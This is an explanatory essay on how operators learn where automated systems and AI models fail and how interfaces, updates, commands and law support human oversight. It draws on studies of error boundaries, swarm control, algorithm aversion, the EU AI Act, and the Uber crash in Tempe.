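*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a simple game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and a simulated AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing.

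The experimenters generated the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. One worker had a Marvin that was always wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and worked out only after about 45 rounds that colour did not matter. Each mistake cost the worker 16 cents. A drone operator who learns by trial and error could lose a drone, which is a good reason to let operators see the planner's typical failures in a simulator.

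Workers earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors (for example, red squares) than when two rules did (red squares and small circles). They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, though not on all of them, workers' decisions improved with practice. When Marvin made errors on 85% of objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50% throughout.

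The payoffs may partly explain this last result. With errors on only one side of the boundary, a worker who knew the rule earned 4 cents for every object outside it. With errors on both sides, accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers had much less to gain from learning the rule. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

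Errors can also seem random just because the operator cannot see what they depend on. Suppose the planner fails wherever a building is newer than the local map. These failures follow a consistent rule, but they will seem random to an operator who cannot see when each part of the map was last updated. Adding those dates to the display would let the operator learn the rule.

Developers can also tell people where a system is weak. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Operators then don't have to discover each weakness through an accident, but developers must first find it through testing.

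Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider the pattern of errors as well as their number, and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system. In an invented example, planner A makes 5 errors in 100 reroutes, scattered over the city, and the operator catches one. Planner B makes 8, all near building sites, and an operator who checks every route there catches 7. Four errors get through with planner A, but only one with planner B. Planner B is better only while the operator keeps checking those routes. The advice is also based on an artificial game, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

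### When an update breaks what people have learned

An update can make an operator's knowledge of a system's failures out of date, even if it makes the system more accurate overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about them.

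They tested such updates in the same assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some workers received a compatible update, which only removed errors, for example by narrowing them from blue squares to small blue squares. Others received an incompatible update, which also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. The compatible update improved workers' results, but workers who received the incompatible one did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved.

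This happened even though workers could earn more with the improved Marvin. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have broken even before the update and made 1 cent per object after it. The loss was partly temporary, because workers recovered as they learned the new pattern. But they saw an error every few rounds. An operator whose planner makes one mistake in 100 reroutes would relearn much more slowly, and might get another update before they had finished.

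To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old drone planner makes 10 errors in 100 reroutes, all near building sites. The operator knows this and catches 9. The new planner makes 6 errors, all along the river, where the old one was always right. It gets 84 of the old planner's 90 correct reroutes right, so its compatibility is 84 ÷ 90, or 93%. But the operator still checks only the building sites, so 6 errors get through instead of 1. A new planner with a high compatibility score can therefore still cause serious harm if its few new errors fall where the operator doesn't check.

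Ordinary training does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to systems that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. They trained an old version of each on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new version was always more accurate overall, but its compatibility with the old one ranged from only 40% to 76%. These were extreme updates, and a mature system that changes less might keep more of its correct answers.

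Their remedy is an extra penalty during training:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual penalty for errors, and D is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old version got right. With λ set to 2, a new error carries three times the penalty of an old error that the update failed to fix. The first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly, but pushing for very high compatibility can reduce it a lot. A developer who chooses the more accurate version can at least tell operators what has changed.

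### Missed hazards and false alarms

Operators can also adapt to the kind of error a system makes, even when they cannot predict each error. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss hazards or to raise false alarms. They measured two kinds of dependence, compliance (responding when the aid raises an alarm) and reliance (used here in the narrower sense of not intervening while the aid is silent).

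Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, but they changed behaviour in opposite ways. People complied more with the aid that missed hazards and relied more on the one that raised false alarms. This is sensible, as an invented example shows. Out of 1,000 encounters, 100 are real hazards, and each aid makes 40 errors:

| | Aid that misses hazards | Aid that raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
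| Alarms | 60, all real | 140, of which 100 are real |
| Silences | 940, of which 40 hide a hazard | 860, all safe |
| Best response | Obey alarms, watch during silences | Check alarms, leave silences alone |

An operator has to watch the two aids at different moments, even though both are 96% accurate and the operator might reasonably trust them equally. The operator could not tell which moments to watch from the accuracy figure or a trust rating.

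In two earlier experiments with a simulated drone, Dixon and Wickens linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance (*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*). But in such experiments a false alarm may be more noticeable than a silent miss, which could explain why people react to them differently. Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable and still found the difference in behaviour. This makes it more likely that people respond to what they learn about the aid from each error.

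### Where language models fail and where people expect them to

People rarely have time to learn a general-purpose language model's error boundary for each task. They tend to assume that the model will get right what they find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including two versions of GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text such as reordering a schedule. Volunteers estimated how hard the questions were, and the researchers converted these estimates into the percentage of people expected to fail.

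On average, models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so difficulty for humans was a useful guide. But it did not identify questions that models would reliably get right. A model could add very long numbers and still fail on "Add 3913 and 92". Later models improved mainly on medium and hard questions, and nearly all still made some errors on the easiest ones. GPT-4 was an exception on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

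The models trained to follow instructions also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer much less often. This finding is less damning than it sounds, because much of what Zhou and colleagues count as avoidance in the early models was text that did not answer the question, rather than a responsible refusal. Still, people can see at once that such text is useless, but they have to check a plausible wrong answer.

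In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. The models made few errors and people misjudged few answers only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are simple to check, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Most participants were not experts, so specialists working in their own field might do better.

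These results are out of date. They do not cover models that reason at length before answering or models that use tools such as calculators, and their error rates cannot be applied to the much stronger models of 2026. Evidence on later models is less systematic. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These examples show that the failures happened, but not how often. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, still describe generative AI as having "jagged intelligence", superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others. They argue that mental models borrowed from ordinary machines or human colleagues do not fit it, but their paper is a theoretical synthesis and does not measure current models.

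A jagged pattern of strengths and weaknesses is especially awkward because of how people learn from mistakes. Across the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn. A person who sees a model fail at a simple sum may then avoid using it, or other AI systems, for tasks those systems would do well. Someone who has seen only the model's successes may trust it with too many tasks.

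Researchers have begun to treat predictability as a goal in its own right. *PredictaBoard* (2025) benchmarks how predictable language models' scores are. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes that a model should answer "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Moros-Daval wants to choose thresholds that take into account how difficult people find the questions, so that on simple questions users get either a correct answer or an admission of ignorance. This would give users a "safe operating area", provided the model's confidence predicts its errors well.

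### When a better system is harder to predict

Improving a planner can make it easier to predict, because it stops making silly mistakes, or harder to predict, because it starts to find good routes the operator would never have thought of. Alonso and de la Puente associate high autonomy with low predictability, and quote Miller's view that transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". By that definition, a planner that starts to find such routes becomes less transparent even if its display stays the same.

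Some loss of predictability may be acceptable if the outcomes stay within bounds. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. Likewise, the drone operator may not need to know which streets drone 3 will follow, as long as it stays above 80 metres over the building district and lands with at least 20% of its battery. If the company allowed only routes that its operators could predict, it would lose much of the benefit of a better planner.

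The case against this view is that surprise is one of the operator's best clues that something has gone wrong. Suppose an old planner surprises the operator with 10 routes in 1,000, and 5 of those are errors. A new planner surprises the operator with 200 routes in 1,000, and only 2 are errors. The new planner is safer on its own, but the chance that a surprising route is wrong has fallen from 50% to 1%. The operator will reasonably stop investigating surprises, and will then be unlikely to catch the two errors. Bounds do not fully replace that vigilance, because they cover only the hazards someone thought to list. They can also fail along with the planner. If the software checks its routes against a map that omits the crane, it will find every route within bounds.

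Bounds work best when people can state the serious harms in advance and something other than the planner checks for them. A minimum battery charge is a good example because a separate gauge can measure the charge. Nobody can turn a rule like "Do not endanger anyone on the ground" into a complete list of limits, so the operator still has to judge individual routes.

For those routes, designers could borrow the idea of a trust region and let the planner depart from the expected route only when the gain is worthwhile. Suppose that requiring a saving of at least 5% of the battery cut the number of surprising routes from 200 to 20, and that both errors were still among them. One surprising route in ten would then be wrong. Under the earlier assumptions about checking a route against an aerial photograph, it would be worth a minute of the operator's time to check each of the 20.

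## What lets an operator redirect or stop a system, and does it improve control?

If an operator checks a surprising route and finds a crane on it, what they can do about it depends on the system's directability. The drone operator's console could offer anything from a single red button to a joystick. Each kind of command is useful only if the operator already knows certain things.

### From stopping to steering

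| Command | Drone example | What the operator must see | What the operator must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Make drone 3 hold or land now | That something is wrong | What the drone does once stopped, and for how long it can do it |
| Veto | Cancel a reroute | The proposed route and the hazard on it | What the drone will do instead |
| Choose among plans | Pick one of three routes | How the routes differ in ways that matter | How each route is likely to turn out |
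| Edit a plan or constraint | Draw a no-fly circle round the crane | Which limits the planner is using, and why it chose this route | How later routes will change |
| Change the goal | Put spare battery ahead of punctuality | What the planner is trying to achieve now | How it will pursue the new goal, including side effects |
| Steer continuously | Fly drone 3 by joystick | Position, speed and surroundings, with little delay | How the drone will respond over the next few seconds |

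Even stopping a system, which seems to need the least knowledge, is safe only if the operator can predict the state it leads to. A drone that stops by hovering still drains its battery, and one that cuts its motors falls. A stop command may also come too late, as when a software agent has already sent an email. Vetoing a plan may not remove the hazard either, because a planner whose route past a crane is cancelled may choose another route past the same crane.

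Explanations matter most for editing, because an operator can hardly correct a constraint without knowing that the planner uses it. The operator can still cancel a route without knowing why the planner chose it.

A command that changes how the system plans, rather than a single plan, saves repeated work, but a mistake in it can affect every later plan. Suppose the planner proposes a route past the crane 20 times in a shift. An operator who vetoes 90% of these routes lets two through. One correctly placed no-fly circle prevents all 20. If the operator draws the circle around the wrong building and stops watching, all 20 may get through.

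Continuous steering requires little insight into the planner, because the operator takes over the planning. But it requires constant attention, so an operator who steers one drone has little left for the other three. Delay can also make steering impossible, however skilled the operator is.

### Interdependence analysis

Designers need a way to decide which commands to build and what to display with them. Coactive design, the approach that Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, includes a procedure for this called interdependence analysis:

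1. Break the task into steps, and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each step requires.
2. List the ways the team could share each step, naming one performer and any supporters.
3. Rate the performer as able to do the step reliably, able but not fully reliable, able only with help, or unable.
4. Rate whether each supporter could supply something the performer lacks, make the step more reliable, make it more efficient, or add nothing.
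5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each person or machine must therefore be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Choose displays and commands that meet those requirements, then check whether they have disrupted any other relationship.

The ratings distinguish hard dependencies, where the performer cannot finish without help, from soft ones, where help is optional but useful, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

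The table below applies the procedure to an invented task in which a drone lowers a parcel on a cord into a customer's garden.

| Step | Drone as performer | Operator as supporter | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the garden | Reliable | Can save time if the customer has changed the drop point | The drop point on the map | The drone shows its drop point before descending | The operator can move the drop point |
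| Judge whether the spot is clear | Not fully reliable (may take a glass roof for a patio) | Can make this more reliable | A live picture of the spot | The drone asks whenever it is unsure, and waits | The answer decides whether it descends |
| Hold steady in gusts | Reliable | Adds nothing, because the video lags | – | – | – |
| Free a snagged cord | Can release the cord but cannot tell whether anyone is below | Must confirm that nobody is there | A view straight down | The drone holds its position until it gets an answer | A release command |

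The second row closely follows an example that Johnson and colleagues take from Fong's work. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles but could not always determine whether it could drive through one. It sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question, and made the decision itself if the operator did not answer in time.

A full analysis would also reverse the roles, for example by having the operator fly the drone by hand while the software warns of obstacles. Johnson and colleagues aim for only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the designer has chosen, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

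The ratings are only as good as the designer's judgement, and they can hide how the operator's workload grows with the number of drones. If each drone sends six questions an hour and each answer takes 90 seconds, the operator can support any one drone. Four drones take up 36 minutes of each hour, but ten would need 90 minutes, which is more than the operator has.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Because the network delay was at least half a second, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put great effort into a reliable walking algorithm. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so the team never automated that step.

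Their experience with scripts shows why the last step of the procedure matters. The team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it. The replay failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script didn't let the operator check it either. The team then made the script pause and show each action before it ran. The operator could see a failure coming but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The team considered the design good enough only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

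In the contest's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved single joints, and three of the five runs would have failed without them, so designers can't safely remove a command just because operators rarely use it.

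The team scored 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging but does not show how much the method contributed, because the 26 teams also differed in software and skill. The progress from blind script to visible script to editable script is more informative, although it is also not a controlled comparison and comes from the designers' own account.

### When more autonomy stopped helping

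The same research group had earlier tested what happens when designers add autonomy and nothing else. In the experiment that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, describe, 24 students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in. The agent never made mistakes at its assigned tasks, so overtrust could not explain poor results. Each student played with four versions of it:

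| Version | What the student commanded | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Every move, such as "go to room" or "pick up block" | Nothing |
| Combined moves | Short sequences, such as "go to and enter room" | Nothing |
| Delegated search | "Find this colour" or "deliver this colour" | Which room to search |
| Fully autonomous | One command to start | Everything |

The agent reported when it had finished a command and gave no other information. Students found the more autonomous versions less demanding to work with, but they were also less aware of what the agent was doing and would do next. The fully autonomous version blocked the student's way into rooms far more often, and the student and agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. When asked which team performed best, 63% of students chose the one with delegated search and 17% chose the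 one with the fully autonomous agent.

The evidence on speed is weak. Average completion time fell as autonomy rose, then went up again for the fully autonomous agent, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that full autonomy was not the fastest version for 20 of the 24 students (83%), but about 18 of 24 would be expected by chance if the four versions were equally fast. The safer conclusion is that full autonomy made coordination worse and brought no clear gain in speed.

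The experiment also does not show which missing factor was responsible, because students who used the fully autonomous agent could neither see which block it was after nor tell it to fetch a different one. Two further versions would separate these causes, one displaying the agent's next block and the other letting the student reserve a colour.

A smaller study suggests what support people would want. Twelve people played the same game in all-human teams of various sizes and could talk freely. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report in *RT4T* that about 60% of the messages were updates on progress or on where blocks were, though the teams could have finished without them. Progress updates came to dominate as the order of the blocks became more complex. Frequent messages are not necessarily useful, but the fully autonomous agent sent neither kind of update.

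### How much influence over a swarm?

Swarms are a good test of whether an operator needs as much influence as possible, because their robots can reach sensible decisions together without an operator, and a forceful operator can override those decisions.

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people guide simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots searching for information. Simple autonomous swarms beat the operators in open terrain. Among complex obstacles, the autonomous swarms' performance dropped significantly, while the operators' stayed about the same. The operators fell short of the task's benchmarks in every environment. Their advantage was thus in adapting to conditions that the software handled badly. The 2020 experiment with four drone collectives fits this pattern, since operators there added most on hard problems when they used the algorithm biased towards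 nearby sites.

Misinformed operators can do serious harm if their commands are strong. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a robot swarm that chooses a site much as honeybees do, and the operator could place beacons. A weak beacon attracted most of the exploring robots that came near it. A strong beacon also drew robots out from the hub, and those robots ignored sites elsewhere.

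When a simulated operator kept promoting a bad site, the strong beacon could make the swarm choose it. The swarm chose the best site more often with the weak beacon. In another test, the operator did not know that the best site was surrounded by traps that destroyed robots. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

Swarms also make bad choices alone. In one of Ashcraft and colleagues' simulations, poorer sites stood between the hub and the best ones, and the share of runs in which the swarm chose the best site fell from 95% to 55%. A simple model shows how this changes the value of influence. If the operator's choice prevails in a share w of decisions, then

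accuracy = w × h + (1 − w) × s

where h is how often the operator is right and s is how often the swarm is right alone. For an operator who is right 80% of the time:

| | Swarm alone | Weak influence (w = 0.2) | Strong influence (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sites in plain view | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Best sites hidden | 55% | 60% | 75% |

Ashcraft and colleagues propose a "sweet spot" of moderate influence. In this model, a moderate setting limits the harm from a wrong guess when designers do not know whether the operator or the swarm will be better informed. It is never the best setting for a known situation. This protection matters more when mistakes are irreversible, as with the traps. An operator who intervened only when they knew better could use strong influence safely, but they would need to know what the swarm knows.

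Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, describe a similar trade-off between influence and fault tolerance, the swarm's ability to keep working despite errors and losses. Their curves are hypothetical. They compare four ways to influence a swarm, which differ in what the operator has to know:

| Method | What the operator does | Advantage | Drawback |
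|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Changes the rules each robot follows, such as how long it explores | Needs no view of the robots and little follow-up | Hard to use without understanding how the robots decide |
| By association | Steers a few real or virtual robots that influence the rest | A person can manage a few robots but not hundreds | Needs knowledge of how individual robots are moving |
| Environmental | Places virtual objects that attract or repel robots | Easy to grasp | Takes attention, and assumes the operator knows the area better than the swarm |
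| Strategic | Selects a ready-made behaviour or changes what counts as a good site | Lets the operator concentrate on the mission | The swarm cannot correct a poor decision |

Kolling and colleagues compared two other ways to direct a robot swarm, selection and beacon control. With selection control, operators picked a group of robots and gave it a new behaviour. This requires knowing the robots' positions, but operators can keep directing the same group as it moves. With beacon control, they placed a marker that changed the behaviour of any robot in range, including later arrivals, which works even if nobody knows where the robots are. Selection generally gave better results and coped better with larger swarms, so the method that required more observability also gave more effective control when the robots' positions were known.

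Crandall and colleagues deliberately limit the operator's influence over a robot swarm. The operator steers by placing attractors and repellents, but these expire, some robots ignore them, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck, but they also mean the operator has to keep repeating a correct command.

A more ambitious solution is to adjust the operator's influence over the swarm automatically, using feedback from both. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, built software to do this. It worked with simulated operators but failed with real ones, so simulated operators are a poor basis for deciding how much software should discount a person's commands.

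### Control or the feeling of control?

People seem to value influence over an algorithm even when they have little of it. They often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes forecasting tasks in which people earned money for accuracy. In three studies, participants chose a flawed algorithm much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and this improved their performance. The preference held even when they could make only small changes, and the size of the permitted change made little difference.

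In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a larger allowance for adjusting the algorithm's forecasts did not attract people more, as it should have if they wanted the power to correct errors. This suggests that they wanted some say in the result more than they wanted effective control. The option to adjust still reduced disuse, because people who would have relied on their own worse forecasts used better ones.

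It would do much less about misuse. If the delivery company let its operator shift any route by up to 10 metres, the operator might accept more good routes and feel more responsible for them, but a 10-metre shift would not clear a crane with a 60-metre arm. To distinguish real control from the feeling of control, an experimenter could include some routes with errors that the operator can fix within the permitted range and some with errors that the operator cannot. Operators with real control would fix the first group and refuse the second, while those who only felt in control might adjust and accept both.

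Who starts the automation may also matter. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, they handled four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering radio calls. They could hand any task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, either on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped.

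Aviators who used the automation more scored higher, by about one point for every ten percentage points of extra use, but they did not report less workload. Their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25. They followed prompts more often when their workload was higher.

Aviators used the automation for longer overall when they started it themselves than when they were prompted, and Ranes and colleagues conclude that operators' agency is important. A simpler explanation may be timing, since a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, partway through the trial, while aviators could start the automation themselves at any time. They also presumably started it when they already wanted to use it. A better test would randomly assign some aviators to start the automation themselves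 and others to have it start at the same moments without their choice.

The study could easily have missed a moderate correlation with trust, because with 17 people a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. More worrying for oversight, the aviators used the 70% reliable automation about as much as the 90% reliable automation, even though they were free to switch it on and off. The trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability.

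Having a command available can also tempt people to use it. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a 2026 study of people who remotely monitor automated vehicles, tested an interface with a timer showing how long a vehicle had been stationary and a visual alert that appeared ten seconds after it stopped. Operators became more likely to intervene when the alert was removed, although the researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. The researchers conclude that clear feedback on the system's state relieves the pressure to act and reassures operators that waiting can be the right response.

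This is plausible, because an operator who sees the alert knows that the system has registered the stop. But operators might also have learned from the alert to leave the decision to the interface. Fewer interventions are an improvement only if operators still help the vehicles that are really stuck, so a designer would need to check that both missed and needless interventions stay low.

### What the law requires

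The European Union's AI Act covers information and intervention in separate articles, both of which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight.

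Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article mentions stopping and overriding, but not editing a plan or changing a goal.

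The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold. The two articles apply only indirectly to drones that fall under EU aviation law, because the Act requires the Commission to take the articles into account when it writes aviation rules.

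The Act exempts military systems. The US Department of Defense has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control each weapon manually.

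The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and a way for them to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input. These limits direct the weapon in advance, which matters when events move too fast for an operator to veto an attack. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

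### Is a power to override enough?

An operator can have the formal power to override a system without having control of it, as the Patriot crews' veto showed. In many of the experiments on explanations and transparency, participants were likewise free to refuse wrong advice but often accepted it. A rule that required only a stop button would not address this problem. Article 14 sets a better standard by requiring effective oversight, but it does not specify how many errors an effective overseer must catch.

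Researchers studying meaningful human control try to specify what people need beyond the ability to override a system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. It became a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year. Liu and Xu argue that, in addition to the right to operate a system, people must understand how it makes decisions, have effective means of intervention, and remain traceably responsible for the result. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, for example, the system must accept the correction and act on it. Liu and Xu also cite a definition by Boardman and Butcher that requires informed choices and enough time to make them.

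On this view, the objection is correct, because an operator who has a veto but no time or understanding would not have meaningful control, whatever functions the console provides.

Another reply is that control need not depend on the operator intervening. Under the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, a drone that reliably keeps clear of playgrounds because people care about children's safety is partly under human control even if no operator intervenes. Liu and Xu similarly describe meaningful human control as preserving responsibility without constant operational control. This reply suits systems that are too fast or too numerous to supervise one decision at a time. Its weakness is that someone has to anticipate the reasons that will matter, which the planner's designers failed to do in the case of the crane.

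Liu and Xu also propose dividing authority by risk. AI could decide routine matters alone and act under supervision when the risk is moderate, while people would make the final decision when the risk is high. This is a sensible way to allocate attention, but giving a person the final decision helps only if they can judge the case. For example, wrong AI advice misled radiologists who had the final say.

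Critics object that the concept is too vague to apply. It has no agreed definition, and Liu and Xu note that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The US government's own standard is hardly more precise, since it describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies between weapons and situations. Vagueness matters because people also use these concepts to assign blame. Liu and Xu argue that responsibility becomes clearer when people can show that they met reasonable duties of control. But if a company counts a veto as control, it can blame an operator who never had a realistic chance to use the veto.

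A company could reduce this risk by measuring how much its override helps. It could run 50 bad reroutes in a simulator at the normal workload, once with the operator's commands working and once with them disconnected, and count the collisions. If there were 40 collisions with the commands disconnected and 36 with them working, the operator would have very little control over collisions despite being able to override every route.

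## When should information and the chance to intervene arrive?

An operator whose commands prevent only 4 of 40 collisions may be careless, or may get each warning too late to use it. A time budget helps to tell these cases apart:

spare time = time until harm − time to notice, understand, decide and act − time for the system to respond

We measure the time until harm from the moment the operator could first learn of the problem, assuming that nobody intervenes. Suppose drone 3 is 20 seconds from the crane when its new route appears on the map. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the change, 5 to see that the route crosses the building site, 3 to decide and 2 to press cancel. The drone then needs 3 seconds to stop. That leaves 20 − 14 − 3 = 3 seconds to spare. If the operator spends the first 10 seconds landing drone 1, they will press cancel 7 seconds too late to keep drone 3 from hitting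 the crane.

Different design features speed up different steps in the operator's response. A sound shortens the time to notice, and a crane symbol on the map shortens the time to understand. An extra line of explanation takes time to read, so it has to save more time than that or prevent a wrong decision. The 30-second wait that made Buçinca's participants think before they saw advice would use up the whole time budget.

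A time budget that is long enough on average can still be too short often. If the operator and drone together need 17 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, they will exceed a 20-second budget about one time in six.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

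| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and Herzberg is now where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert |
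| About 1 | The operator looks up from a phone |
| 0.2 | The one-second pause ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software took 4.4 seconds, most of the available time, to go from detecting the object to recognizing an emergency. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that the object was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

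The one-second pause used up most of the remaining time. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began, so the design relied on the operator having already seen the danger. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

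According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This estimate is conservative because it allows 2.1 seconds for stopping, as if the car kept its full speed while braking. At the braking force the police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. An attentive driver would therefore have had about 2.8 seconds after the bend to start braking.

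The same calculation shows that the alert could have done little. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but the car needed 1.1 seconds to stop. Without the pause, it could have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, leaving the operator 0.1 seconds to react. Earlier in the trip, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after a different alert. With that response time, the warning would have had to come about 4.1 seconds before impact, when the software still classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. A better alert alone would not have been enough, because the car needed software that recognised the danger sooner, an operator who was already watching, or brakes that worked without the operator.

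The car did have such brakes. Volvo, the manufacturer, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so this is a best case. Still, 1.4 seconds was usually enough for the automatic brakes in the simulation, while a person would have had 0.3 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act.

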